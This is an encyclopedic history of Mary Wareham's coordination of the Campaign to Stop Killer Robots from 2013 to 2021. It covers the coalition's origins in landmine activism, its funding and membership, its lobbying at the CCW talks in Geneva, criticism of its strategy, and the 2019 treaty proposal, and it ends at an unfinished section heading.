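# Mary Wareham and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013 to 2021

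## Mary Wareham and the founding of the campaign

Mary Wareham is a New Zealand disarmament campaigner who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its start in 2012 until March 2021. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) seeking a treaty against weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. Throughout that time, Wareham was also advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch. Most of the campaign's founders had already worked on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and they took much of their method from that work.

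### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

Wareham studied political science at Victoria University of Wellington and spent a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament, according to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Mary Wareham*. In 1996 she joined the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation to assist Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. A handful of NGOs had started that campaign in the early 1990s. It grew to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries, as Williams (1999) recounted in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*.

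Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave the landmine campaign an opportunity in October 1996, when he promised a finished treaty within 14 months. Government representatives in the room criticised him for it, according to *The Ottawa Process*, a study of what NGOs could learn from the negotiations. In September 1997 delegates from more than 100 countries were in Oslo to settle the text. Wareham, by then coordinator of the US landmine campaign, was also there, and was a guest on Democracy Now!'s *Landmines* as the talks opened. China, Russia and the United States had resisted the restrictions. The other governments concluded the treaty without them, and Williams and the landmine campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

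Campaigners concluded that a weapons treaty could be worth having without the largest military powers. Before the landmine treaty was signed, Williams argued in The Ottawa Citizen that it had already stigmatised the weapon, so the absence of the United States, China and Russia mattered less than it seemed. Wareham told the writers' group Collective 20 in 2020 that the number of landmine victims had fallen steadily since 1997. That is consistent with Williams's argument, though mine clearance and the end of particular wars may explain part of the fall.

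From 1998 to 2006, Wareham worked at Human Rights Watch, where she set up and coordinated the Landmine Monitor, a research project that checked whether governments were complying with the Mine Ban Treaty. NGOs ran the project and kept records on each country, work that states might have been expected to do themselves. She used the same method in Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), which surveyed the positions of 97 countries on autonomous weapons.

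Wareham was then advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand from 2006 to 2008, working on cluster munitions and a treaty to regulate the arms trade, according to her Fair Observer profile. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode until someone disturbs them. The ban on them, concluded in 2008, showed that the approach used to ban landmines could work again. Williams, who visited New Zealand during the negotiations, was still untroubled by the major powers' absence. "If the world just sits and waits for the big ones," she told the NZ Herald, and shook her head. The arms trade treaty, which governments adopted only in 2013, sought to regulate weapons sales rather than ban a weapon.

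### The weapon and the two routes to a treaty

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Such weapons are popularly called "killer robots", and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the founders described them more narrowly, as weapons that attack "without any human intervention". A year later, Wareham's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons meeting of experts* (2014) referred to weapons that act "without meaningful human control". The difference matters because an operator who approves every target a screen proposes, with two seconds for each, is intervening but probably does not have meaningful control.

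Armed drones fall outside the definition as long as a remote crew picks the target and fires. Wareham also told Collective 20 that the campaign was not directed at existing defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome or the US Navy's Phalanx gun. Her examples of weapons that did concern it included a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea, the British Taranis aircraft, and the Harpy and Harop, Israeli munitions that loiter in the air before they strike. The distinction is not clear-cut, because Israel was already selling the Harpy and Harop.

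Governments took up the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 125 member states by 2020. Separate agreements added to the convention, called protocols, each cover a particular kind of weapon. One bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, and another, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind.

CCW members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. In her foreword to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Wareham called this the convention's "fundamental weakness", because a small group of states can limit every decision to the least that all will accept. The rule also helps explain why powerful states take part. In the Collective 20 interview, Wareham said the United States let talks begin in the CCW in 2013 "because they thought they could control it".

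A ban could therefore come about in two ways. CCW members could negotiate a new protocol, with the main military powers taking part and each holding a veto. Or a group of willing governments could write a separate treaty, as others had done on landmines and cluster munitions. No outsider can block a treaty of that kind, but it binds only the states that join. Wareham was flexible about the venue. She told Collective 20 that negotiators did not have to be at the United Nations, and that her experience ran "from a football stadium in Dublin to a massive conference hall in Oslo". The campaign's *Our first year of campaigning*, from the end of 2013, had also put the need for a ban above the choice of forum.

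However, a ban on autonomous weapons had to be pre-emptive and would probably also have to survive the opposition of the states building them, and none of the three earlier treaties had done both. Governments adopted the landmine and cluster munition treaties over the objections of great powers, but those weapons had maimed people for decades, and campaigners could bring survivors to the talks. The laser protocol banned a weapon before anyone had used it, but all the CCW's members agreed to it.

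At the campaign's first conference, Steve Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, called the absence of finished weapons "both a disadvantage and a big advantage", according to Wareham's (2013) *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. He thought it would be extremely hard to get rid of the weapons once they reached the battlefield.

### Forming the coalition

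Others had the idea before Wareham or Human Rights Watch did. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics in 2009. He told the London conference that the early years had felt "like shouting down a wind tunnel". In March 2012 Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, called for a ban. Wareham told Collective 20 that the subject had been on a list of concerns at Human Rights Watch for years, but that the arms division had neither the time nor the money for it until 2011. She moved from New Zealand to the United States in 2012.

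On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form the campaign. The NGOs were Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Sharkey's committee, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament body. A month later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report in which Wareham's colleague Bonnie Docherty set out the legal case for a ban. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. About 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs, most of them from Britain, had met the day before to plan the work.

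A steering committee made the campaign's decisions. It had nine member organisations at the launch and eleven by October 2018, after Amnesty International and a Latin American network, SEHLAC, had joined, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). Wareham's title at the start was "initial coordinator". To join, an NGO sent a form to her Human Rights Watch address, according to the notice for Article 36's *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013*.

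This arrangement gave a coalition with almost no money the backing of an experienced full-time organisation. Until 2018 the campaign had no staff of its own, only Wareham. It hired a project officer that June and a media manager the following January. It was also not a legal entity, so Mines Action Canada held its bank account and acted as its legal sponsor, while Human Rights Watch hosted it.

The drawback was that outsiders could easily mistake the coalition for a Human Rights Watch project with one spokeswoman. The campaign's leaders seem to have thought so too. When Wareham handed over to Article 36 in March 2021, they promised a "one voice, many faces" campaign that would reflect "the true nature of a coalition", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022).

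The known early grants were small. The Network for Social Change gave 25,000 dollars in the 2015 financial year, and the Oak Foundation gave the same amount in 2017. Austria became the first government to contribute, with 6,500 euros in September 2018. Donations from several anonymous donors through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva then enabled the campaign to raise the 1.2 million dollars it had budgeted for 2019. In the year to March 2021 it took in about 1.16 million dollars, and most of that again came from anonymous donors in Geneva.

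The campaign's membership rose sharply after its funding increased. *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW meeting* (Wareham, 2018) gives one of the last membership counts before the rise, and *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2021) gives the figures for 2019 and 2020.

| Date | NGOs | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
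| Late 2013 | 48 | 23 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| May 2014 | 51 | 24 | Wareham |
| January 2017 | 68 | 29 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| August 2018 | 76 | 32 | Wareham |
| End of 2018 | 100 | 54 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| August 2019 | 113 | 57 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2020 | 165 | 65 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| March 2021 | 174 | 66 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |

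The campaign gained 28 members in nearly five years, then another 24 in about four months. It attributes the faster growth to a small grants programme that began in April 2018 and supported 69 projects in 34 countries within a year. The grants funded members' campaigning, so local groups had a financial reason to join. The member count is decent evidence of the campaign's reach, but poor evidence of how hard it pressed any government.

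### A small network of professionals

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, offered one explanation for why a coalition formed around this weapon in 2012. She wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva, on the day *Losing Humanity* came out, that in her research on weapons campaigns, the prominence of a cause was best explained by whether Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross were involved. On this view, large organisations act as gatekeepers. Academics had called for action for years to little effect, and the cause became prominent once Human Rights Watch adopted it.

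Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) disagree in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*. They argue that such campaigns arise from a small set of "issue-professionals", people who build their careers around a subject rather than an employer and carry contacts and methods from one organisation to the next. They compared six campaigns, from landmines to killer robots, by mapping links between member organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing careers through public profiles. The same names and humanitarian arguments recurred across the campaigns. Seven of the eight organisations they list on the killer robots steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

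The study names Wareham repeatedly and quotes a May 2017 interview with her. She called the work against landmines the "backbone" of everything she and her colleagues had done since, and said they still had long-standing relationships with the NGOs from that work. She also said that an internal memo on autonomous weapons circulated within Human Rights Watch for about a year from October 2011 "with no particular urgency". Article 36 made its public call in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer that Human Rights Watch acted to keep control of how others framed the issue.

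The paper has good evidence for the network but much thinner evidence for the motive. The order of events fits rivalry, but it fits Wareham's simpler account equally well, in which an overstretched division finally found the time. The theory is also rather easy to adjust to fit the facts. New campaigns are supposed to begin when an old one frees up people and money, but two other disarmament campaigns were already running in 2013, and the paper then uses competition to explain the timing. Website links don't measure commitment very well either. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom scored highest in the killer robots network, although by the paper's own assessment it put few resources into the campaign.

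Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also make three small errors. They date the founding meeting to 17 November 2012, which is a month too late, call Wareham director of the arms division, which was Goose's post, and place her time at Oxfam before her work on the Landmine Monitor. The correct order of her jobs supports their argument just as well, since she left Human Rights Watch for Oxfam and then returned to work on the same cause with many of the same colleagues.

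They found that campaigns run by the same people tend to approach the same funders, and by 2017 three weapons campaigns were doing so at once. Wareham told them that funding "has just been dropping off" and that she was struggling to keep the people she needed. The Geneva donors arrived more than a year later.

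## Lobbying at the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2021

The campaign could take part in CCW meetings but not in their decisions, which governments made by consensus. Registered NGOs attended, spoke from the floor and held lunchtime events. Wareham's task was to find governments willing to ask for a treaty, supply them with arguments, and press the others to explain their positions.

### One meeting, April 2018

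According to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*, preparations for the five-day meeting in April 2018 began in February, when she went to Geneva for two days. She met the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India; Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who would preside over the convention's annual meeting that November; and diplomats from key states.

NGOs could not submit working papers to the CCW. Instead, the campaign wrote a briefing note in English, French and Spanish, and the convention's website linked to it. The note asked governments to come ready to do three things:

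- set out the main features of a working definition of the weapons;
- identify the points at which people must exercise control over a weapon;
- say what outcome they wanted, and resist anything short of a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a new CCW protocol.

These requests closely followed the agenda. Gill had already chosen definitions, human control and policy options as the week's subjects, so the campaign can't take credit for delegates discussing them.

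On the weekend before the meeting, the steering committee met and campaigners worked on their strategy and messages. More than two dozen campaigners from 13 countries then spent the week talking to delegates from over 50 states. Some of this was fact-finding. When China announced that it supported a ban, campaigners asked what the ban would cover, and the Chinese delegation said it would cover use but not development or production.

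The campaign also held two side events. The outside guest at one was Johan Henrik Andresen, who chaired the ethics council of Norway's trillion-dollar state pension fund, and at the other it was the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The first event was about defining autonomous weapons, and its opening speaker began with the difficulty of defining cyber terms, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018). Wareham and Richard Moyes of Article 36 briefed the UN press corps the same day, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom produced five issues of a newsletter for delegates.

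In her closing remarks, *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham (2018) asked governments to bring elements of treaty text to their next session and to commit in November to negotiations. In June she published a report on the week's talks that listed the governments for and against new law.

The meeting made no formal decisions. Gill's summary listed a new treaty as an option, alongside political commitments and greater openness under existing law. Wareham recorded that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiations, and that about two dozen states, most of them European, saw no need for new law yet. Four more countries had endorsed a ban during the week, but any of the five opponents could still block a decision.

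### From informal talks to an expert group

In November 2013, CCW members agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May (Wareham 2014, *Report on Activities*). Within three weeks, campaigners met Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who would chair the talks, to discuss his plans.

The campaign sent 40 people to that first meeting and held daily side events that each drew more than 100 delegates. In her opening statement, Wareham asked governments to move in November to a formal Group of Governmental Experts "with a view to negotiations". She also observed that only the United States and the United Kingdom had publicly explained their policies on the weapons.

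The organisers of the 2014 meeting invited 18 experts to speak, all of them men. Norway and Jody Williams both complained about this during the meeting. The following January, the campaign gave the next chair, Michael Biontino of Germany, an eight-page binder listing women he could invite. Wareham (2015) reported in *Report on Activities* that ten of the 30 speakers in April 2015 were women, three of whom belonged to the campaign. Few of the campaign's requests had such a visible result, though Norway's complaint probably helped.

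The campaign's other early success was promoting the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 had suggested campaigners concentrate on. Most states that spoke in May 2014 stressed the need for such control, and by Wareham's account only India and the United States seemed hesitant about the idea. A year later, 18 of the 32 countries in the opening debate expressed interest in the concept, but France called it too vague. Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reported wide agreement that control mattered but no consensus on how to secure it.

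Wareham kept asking for the expert group because CCW members had used such groups for two decades, on subjects from landmines to cluster munitions. Despite their name, these groups are open to every interested state and to registered NGOs, and the UN translates their key documents. Wareham hoped that one on autonomous weapons would lead to a negotiating mandate at the convention's five-yearly Review Conference in December 2016. At least a dozen states supported creating the group in April 2015. France and India preferred to renew the existing mandate, and the United Kingdom wanted another informal meeting.

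That November, Wareham urged governments to make progress. They agreed to a third week of informal talks and this time allowed participants to make recommendations by consensus, according to the mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Kelley Sayler, in *More of the Same*, thought the April 2016 meeting largely repeated the previous two, but participants used the new mandate to recommend creating the expert group.

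In September, Wareham backed the recommendation and asked for as much meeting time as possible (Wareham, 2016, *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, CCW Fifth Review Conference Preparatory Committee*). In December she led a delegation of about 30 to the Review Conference. Russia had said it was too early for formal discussions but did not block consensus (Abramson, 2017, *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*), and the conference created the group on 16 December.

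Human Rights Watch (2016) said the decision could set the course toward a ban, while Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* judged regulation still unlikely. Wareham got the body she had asked for in May 2014, but without the "view to negotiations" she had wanted. She had also wanted more meeting time. PAX, the Dutch member of the campaign, had expected about six weeks of meetings over two years. The conference set aside ten days for 2017, but the group met for only five, in November. When that session ended with a plan for more discussion in 2018, the campaign called the mandate "unambitious", according to Common Dreams (2017).

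The attendance figures below come from the campaign's reports. They look reliable, since they differ by no more than two from the figures in Arms Control Today, Sayler and the Arms Control Association for the meetings those sources covered.

| Meeting | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014, informal | 87 | Chair's report |
| April 2015, informal | 90 | Chair's report |
| April 2016, informal | 94 | Recommendation to form an expert group |
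| November 2017, expert group | 86 | Recommendation to continue in 2018 |
| April 2018, expert group | 84 | No formal decision |
| November 2019, annual meeting | 91 | Mandate on a "normative and operational framework" |

Government attendance at the talks was high from the start and then stayed level. The campaign gained members and money after 2018, but this did not bring many more governments to the talks.

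### The attempt to get a negotiating mandate

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW start negotiating a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Wareham (2018) supported the proposal and named the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement as allies. She was less patient than in 2014, saying that requests for more time "increasingly sound like excuses" and that codes of conduct and "meek political declarations" would not be enough.

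Governments extended the expert group's discussions by seven days in 2019 but did not agree to negotiate. They also adopted guiding principles, one of which affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

In a March 2019 statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham gave the group nine reasons for a treaty. She said it would strengthen the existing laws of war, give every state the same rules, make the weapons plainly illegal even in countries that do not review new weapons, settle a legal definition, and close the gap in accountability for unlawful deaths. She said it would also halt development before an arms race, answer moral objections to killing by machine, meet public demand for regulation, and give companies the clarity to continue civilian research. She ended by saying that if the CCW could not deliver a negotiating mandate that year, it was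 "time to look elsewhere".

At the August session, Russia and the United States again called a treaty premature. The group did add a principle on "human-machine interaction". It made the right amount of human involvement depend on a range of factors, but gave little guidance on how much was enough.

In September, foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration that included the goal of a "normative framework". Wareham welcomed it as a step toward a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) also raised the problem that governments interpreted the phrase differently, some as guidelines that left the law unchanged and others as a new treaty.

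The annual meeting in November 2019 adopted much the same wording. Members told the expert group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" and gave it ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020). They also endorsed the guiding principles but could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, Owen LeGrone reported in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*. The ambiguous wording probably made agreement possible, since Russia and the United States could accept a "framework" without accepting a treaty. At the meeting, Wareham's delegation introduced the campaign's paper on what a treaty should contain.

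The group was due to meet in June and August 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule. More than 60 countries joined an online forum that Germany hosted in April. The expert group met for only one week that year, in September, with some delegates taking part by video. It had not held another formal session by the time Wareham handed over in March 2021.

### The case against a treaty

Some states that opposed a treaty argued that existing law was enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever the weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the NGO takes its name, also requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. A weapon that fails this review is already illegal, and by this argument there is no reason to ban one that passes. According to Wareham, the United Kingdom said in April 2015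 that it was "not convinced" of the value of more guidelines or legislation. The United States proposed a non-binding document on how to carry out the reviews.

The campaign answered part of this well in its March 2019 statement, pointing out that only about 30 states conduct such reviews, that their standards vary, and that they never publish the results. However, better reviews might fix these problems without a ban.

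Russia relied more on the argument that a treaty was premature. In May 2014, its delegation said the discussion was only beginning and that nobody had defined the subject. This was reasonable at the time, when most delegations described the weapons as not yet developed. The argument became less convincing over time, partly because the states asking for more discussion also refused to let it produce any result.

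But autonomous weapons were hard to define. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, noted that governments agreed to ban landmines before working out a definition. They doubted that this could work for autonomous weapons, because the category might include homing munitions and other guided weapons that armies already used. Wareham held that negotiating a treaty was the way to settle the definition.

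According to Wareham's summary of the May 2014 talks, US delegates also argued that unmanned systems could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and that defensive weapons protected people from attacks that came with little warning. Israel told the 2015 meeting that careful use of autonomous weapons might promote compliance with the laws of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had gone further in a 2014 debate with Noel Sharkey, saying that well-designed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers, but he supported a moratorium until states could agree on what they were regulating.

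Some of these benefits do not depend on removing human control, since a guided weapon can be accurate while a person still chooses the target. Defence against incoming missiles is a harder case because a person may be too slow, but the campaign had largely conceded this point by leaving existing defensive systems alone. Horowitz and Macdonald thought the military stakes might matter most. Armies could give up landmines fairly easily because newer technology did the same job, but no one yet knew how useful autonomous weapons would be, and a state without them might face an enemy that had them.

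### Criticism of the campaign's strategy

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted the campaign to succeed. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer called its strategy "suboptimal". Sauer belonged to Sharkey's committee and had spoken for it at the first Geneva meeting. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the efforts to ban blinding lasers and landmines, and found that it had copied methods that suited those weapons better.

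| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots": vivid, but sounds like science fiction |
| Visible harm | A familiar and feared injury | Victims, photographs and hospital data | No victims or typical injury yet |
| Legal basis | Ban on unnecessary suffering | Duty to spare civilians | Human control, not yet a binding rule |
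| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | Separate treaty | CCW, with talk of leaving |

Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was good at building a coalition and educating diplomats. They mainly objected that it treated autonomous weapons as a category, like mines, when autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. They also thought it risky to argue that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make that untrue.

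They recommended that the campaign argue mainly from human dignity, which technical progress would not affect. They also recommended that it ask for a positive obligation to keep human control, rather than a ban, and that it stay in the CCW but press for majority voting, since the convention does not strictly require consensus.

The advice on dignity is persuasive. The disagreement over positive obligations was smaller than it looks. Wareham had written in 2015 that banning the weapons and requiring human control were effectively the same, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that the campaign's 2019 treaty paper had begun to adopt their approach. Majority voting seems the weakest of the three proposals. The states that opposed a treaty would surely have resisted losing their veto. And because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, one adopted over American and Russian objections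 would have bound much the same countries as a separate treaty.

Rosert and Sauer opposed leaving the CCW because too few states backed a ban (30 at the time) and none had offered to lead. The second reason is stronger, because by their own account only 25 states had supported a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo, and that process produced a treaty.

In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, written for World Politics Review after the December 2021 Review Conference, Charli Carpenter pointed out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one failed Review Conference, while the campaign against killer robots had stayed for two. She was surprised that it had not left after 2016, but she did not think the time had been wasted. In her view, campaigners use the CCW to recruit friendly governments rather than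 to persuade the ones with a veto. Much of that work happens in corridors and coffee shops, and the pandemic had made it much harder.

The campaign stayed in the talks because earlier CCW expert groups had led to binding protocols, as Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) noted, and because the laser protocol was the closest precedent for a pre-emptive ban. In May 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) still described the convention as a useful place for governments to work out their views, but acknowledged that the talks had produced little of lasting value. It asked for measurable progress by December 2021.

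The campaign let its 2019 deadline pass, though Wareham was still open to another venue when she spoke to Collective 20 in 2020. But NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference by themselves, and no government had offered to do for autonomous weapons what Canada had done for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Carpenter expected one to come forward soon and was certain that the next meeting on a treaty would not be in Geneva, but the expert group met there again in March 2022.

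## What the campaign asked for and which states backed it

In November 2019, Wareham's delegation introduced *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) in Geneva. The paper outlined a treaty and left the exact wording to governments. Wareham's colleague Bonnie Docherty, who also taught at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, prepared it for the campaign with her students. In February 2020, Docherty added questions and answers under the same title. Six students worked on the two papers, according to the International Human Rights Clinic (2020), and Docherty presented both at Germany's online forum that April.

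### The clauses of the 2019 paper

The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data. A person may switch on such a weapon, but its sensors determine which object it hits. Docherty credited this way of grouping weapons to Richard Moyes of Article 36 and his August 2019 paper, *Target Profiles*. A target profile is the pattern of data that represents a target to the weapon, such as a certain weight, heat or sound.

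The scope is deliberately broad so that no troubling weapon escapes scrutiny, but the restrictions are narrower. They depend on meaningful human control, which Docherty divided into three groups of components:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the surroundings, knows how the weapon works and what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- **Technological:** the weapon behaves predictably and reliably, passes relevant information to the operator, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
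- **Operational:** limits apply to the types of target, the area, how long the weapon operates, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the attack.

No single component is enough, and merely turning a weapon on would not count as control.

States would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as war. Docherty tied the obligation to conduct rather than to particular machines so that it would still apply to technology nobody had foreseen.

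The prohibitions would bar states from developing, producing or using weapons that are unacceptable by design. These include weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. The treaty could also ban weapons that select people as targets, even under human control. Docherty argued that killing people based on sensor data violates their dignity, and that such weapons might single people out by age, gender or other social identities, intentionally or not.

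The treaty would set positive obligations for the remaining weapons within its scope. A state might have to ensure that operators understand a weapon before activating it, ensure that the weapon meets minimum standards of reliability, or use it only within a set time and area.

### Three invented examples

The following weapons are illustrations and do not come from the campaign's papers.

The treaty would apply to a warship's gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires without waiting for an order, because sensor processing determines the target. However, the gun attacks missiles rather than people, operates within tight limits, and has a crew who can override it. For similar reasons, Docherty's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the February 2020 questions and answers, described the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that a final treaty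 would probably not prohibit. The operational limits have to compensate for the crew having almost no time to deliberate over each shot. The case would be harder if the gun also fired at crewed aircraft, because its target profile would describe a machine but the shot would kill the people inside. The paper does not settle whether that counts as targeting people.

A ban on weapons that target people would outlaw a drone that searches a valley for body heat and attacks anyone it finds, even if its operator understood it perfectly, limited it to one hour and could call it back. Without that ban, meeting those conditions might make the drone legal.

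The campaign's papers differ on how firmly it wanted this ban. In November 2019, Docherty wrote that the treaty "could" include it. Her questions and answers in February 2020 listed it without qualification, but her *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020) used "could" again that June. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended that a treaty "should" include it. Under the firmer version, a border sentry robot that chose its own human targets would be illegal, however carefully an army used it.

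The dignity argument supports a complete ban only if one also accepts that nobody should let a machine choose a person to kill, even under supervision. A soldier using a thermal sight acts on body heat too. The soldier may notice that someone is surrendering, but so might a drone operator who has a live picture and can stop the attack.

Finally, the prohibition clearly covers a weapon that is instructed to attack tanks but adds trucks to its targets after launch, since Docherty gave weapons that change critical settings without human authorisation as an example. The Netherlands, which rejected a ban, also considered weapons that alter their own goals or parameters illegal under existing law, according to Wareham's 2020 survey for Human Rights Watch.

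A harder case is a weapon that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of images but whose software does not change after launch. Its users may still be unable to explain the rules it follows. The 2020 questions and answers gave weapons that "apply force based on machine learning" as an example of excessive complexity. Read literally, this wording could ban any weapon with learned image recognition, even one used only against tanks in an empty desert.

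### How the proposal differed from a plain ban

A plain ban outlaws one type of weapon and does not regulate the others. This is difficult with autonomous weapons because the same drone might be under meaningful control during ten minutes over open sea but not during a week over a city. Rosert and Sauer argued, for much the same reason, that autonomous weapons cannot be banned as a category. Docherty proposed banning weapons that are unacceptable by design and regulating how armies use the others. She argued that these positive obligations would not weaken the ban, because they would cover only weapons outside it.

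The treaty would also go further than the existing laws of war by covering development and production. Docherty wrote that it would ban research into technology that could be used only for fully autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them. Civilian and unarmed military work could continue. The Dutch government thought a ban unfeasible mainly because most artificial intelligence comes from civilian developers. Docherty's rule would protect those developers, but it would probably not stop much research that a military could later use.

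Negotiators would still have to decide how much time an operator needs, how large an area is too large, which components of control are required, how the rules would apply to existing weapons, and how to check compliance. Docherty called for rigorous verification but did not explain how inspectors could tell what a weapon's software would do.

Some governments objected to the idea of human control itself. Russia called it subjective and irrelevant in November 2019, and India had earlier worried that it might make the weapons seem legitimate. Docherty answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that international law already relies on terms such as "effective control", including when courts hold commanders responsible for their subordinates, and that such terms become clearer over time. This is a fair defence, but courts judge commanders after the event, while a weapons designer needs to know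 beforehand what is legal.

Docherty was also the lead writer of Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which Wareham helped to review and edit. It compared the proposed clauses with earlier agreements:

| Proposed element | Precedent |
|---|---|
| General obligation | A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions states the basic duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, then gives detailed rules |
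| Prohibitions | The landmine treaty bans mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control |
| Positive obligations | The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to assess risks before exporting weapons |

The landmine comparison is the most useful because governments had already made an explosive's legality depend on who decides when it goes off. But inspectors can examine a mine's trigger much more easily than a weapon's software.

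The report also cited a review of 36 sets of principles for artificial intelligence, 64 percent of which included human control of technology. The idea was therefore familiar, but the principles are not binding, so they are not evidence that armies would accept it.

### The Country Views list

The campaign recorded government positions in its Country Views list. It counted a state as supporting a ban only if the state had called for one in its own name. The April 2018 edition, *Country Views on Killer Robots*, noted that a group of African states wanted a ban and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted a treaty with prohibitions or restrictions, but it did not add their members to the total on that basis.

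| Date | Total | States added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 1 | Pakistan |
| May 2014 | 5 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba |
| November 2015 | 9 | Ghana, Bolivia, Palestine, Zimbabwe |
| April 2016 | 14 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua |
| December 2016 | 19 | Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala |
| November 2017 | 22 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda |
| April 2018 | 26 | Austria, China, Djibouti, Colombia |
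| November 2018 | 28 | El Salvador, Morocco |
| October 2019 | 30 | Jordan, Namibia |

Support grew fastest in 2016, when ten states joined the list. Only two joined in 2019. Half of the final 30 were in Latin America, and Austria was the only European Union member among them.

The share of participating governments that wanted a ban also rose, so the increase in supporters was not just a result of more countries joining the discussion. In March 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016) listed nine supporters among the 66 countries that had spoken on the subject, or about 14 percent. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) listed 30 among 93, or 32 percent.

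The lists did not define what wording counted as a call for a ban, and the boundary was sometimes unclear. According to Wareham's survey, Colombia asked in April 2018 for a treaty to retain meaningful human control, and Luxembourg asked in March 2019 for a binding instrument with a duty to maintain human control. The list included Colombia but not Luxembourg. Zambia was also missing, although it had told a 2016 meeting that "a ban must be on the table" and called for a new treaty in 2017.

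The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (November 2018) listed 12 states that did not support negotiating a treaty. The edition from eleven months later listed eight. Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden had been dropped, but the heading now referred to "firm opposition", so their removal may reflect the stricter wording rather than any change of policy.

### The August 2020 survey

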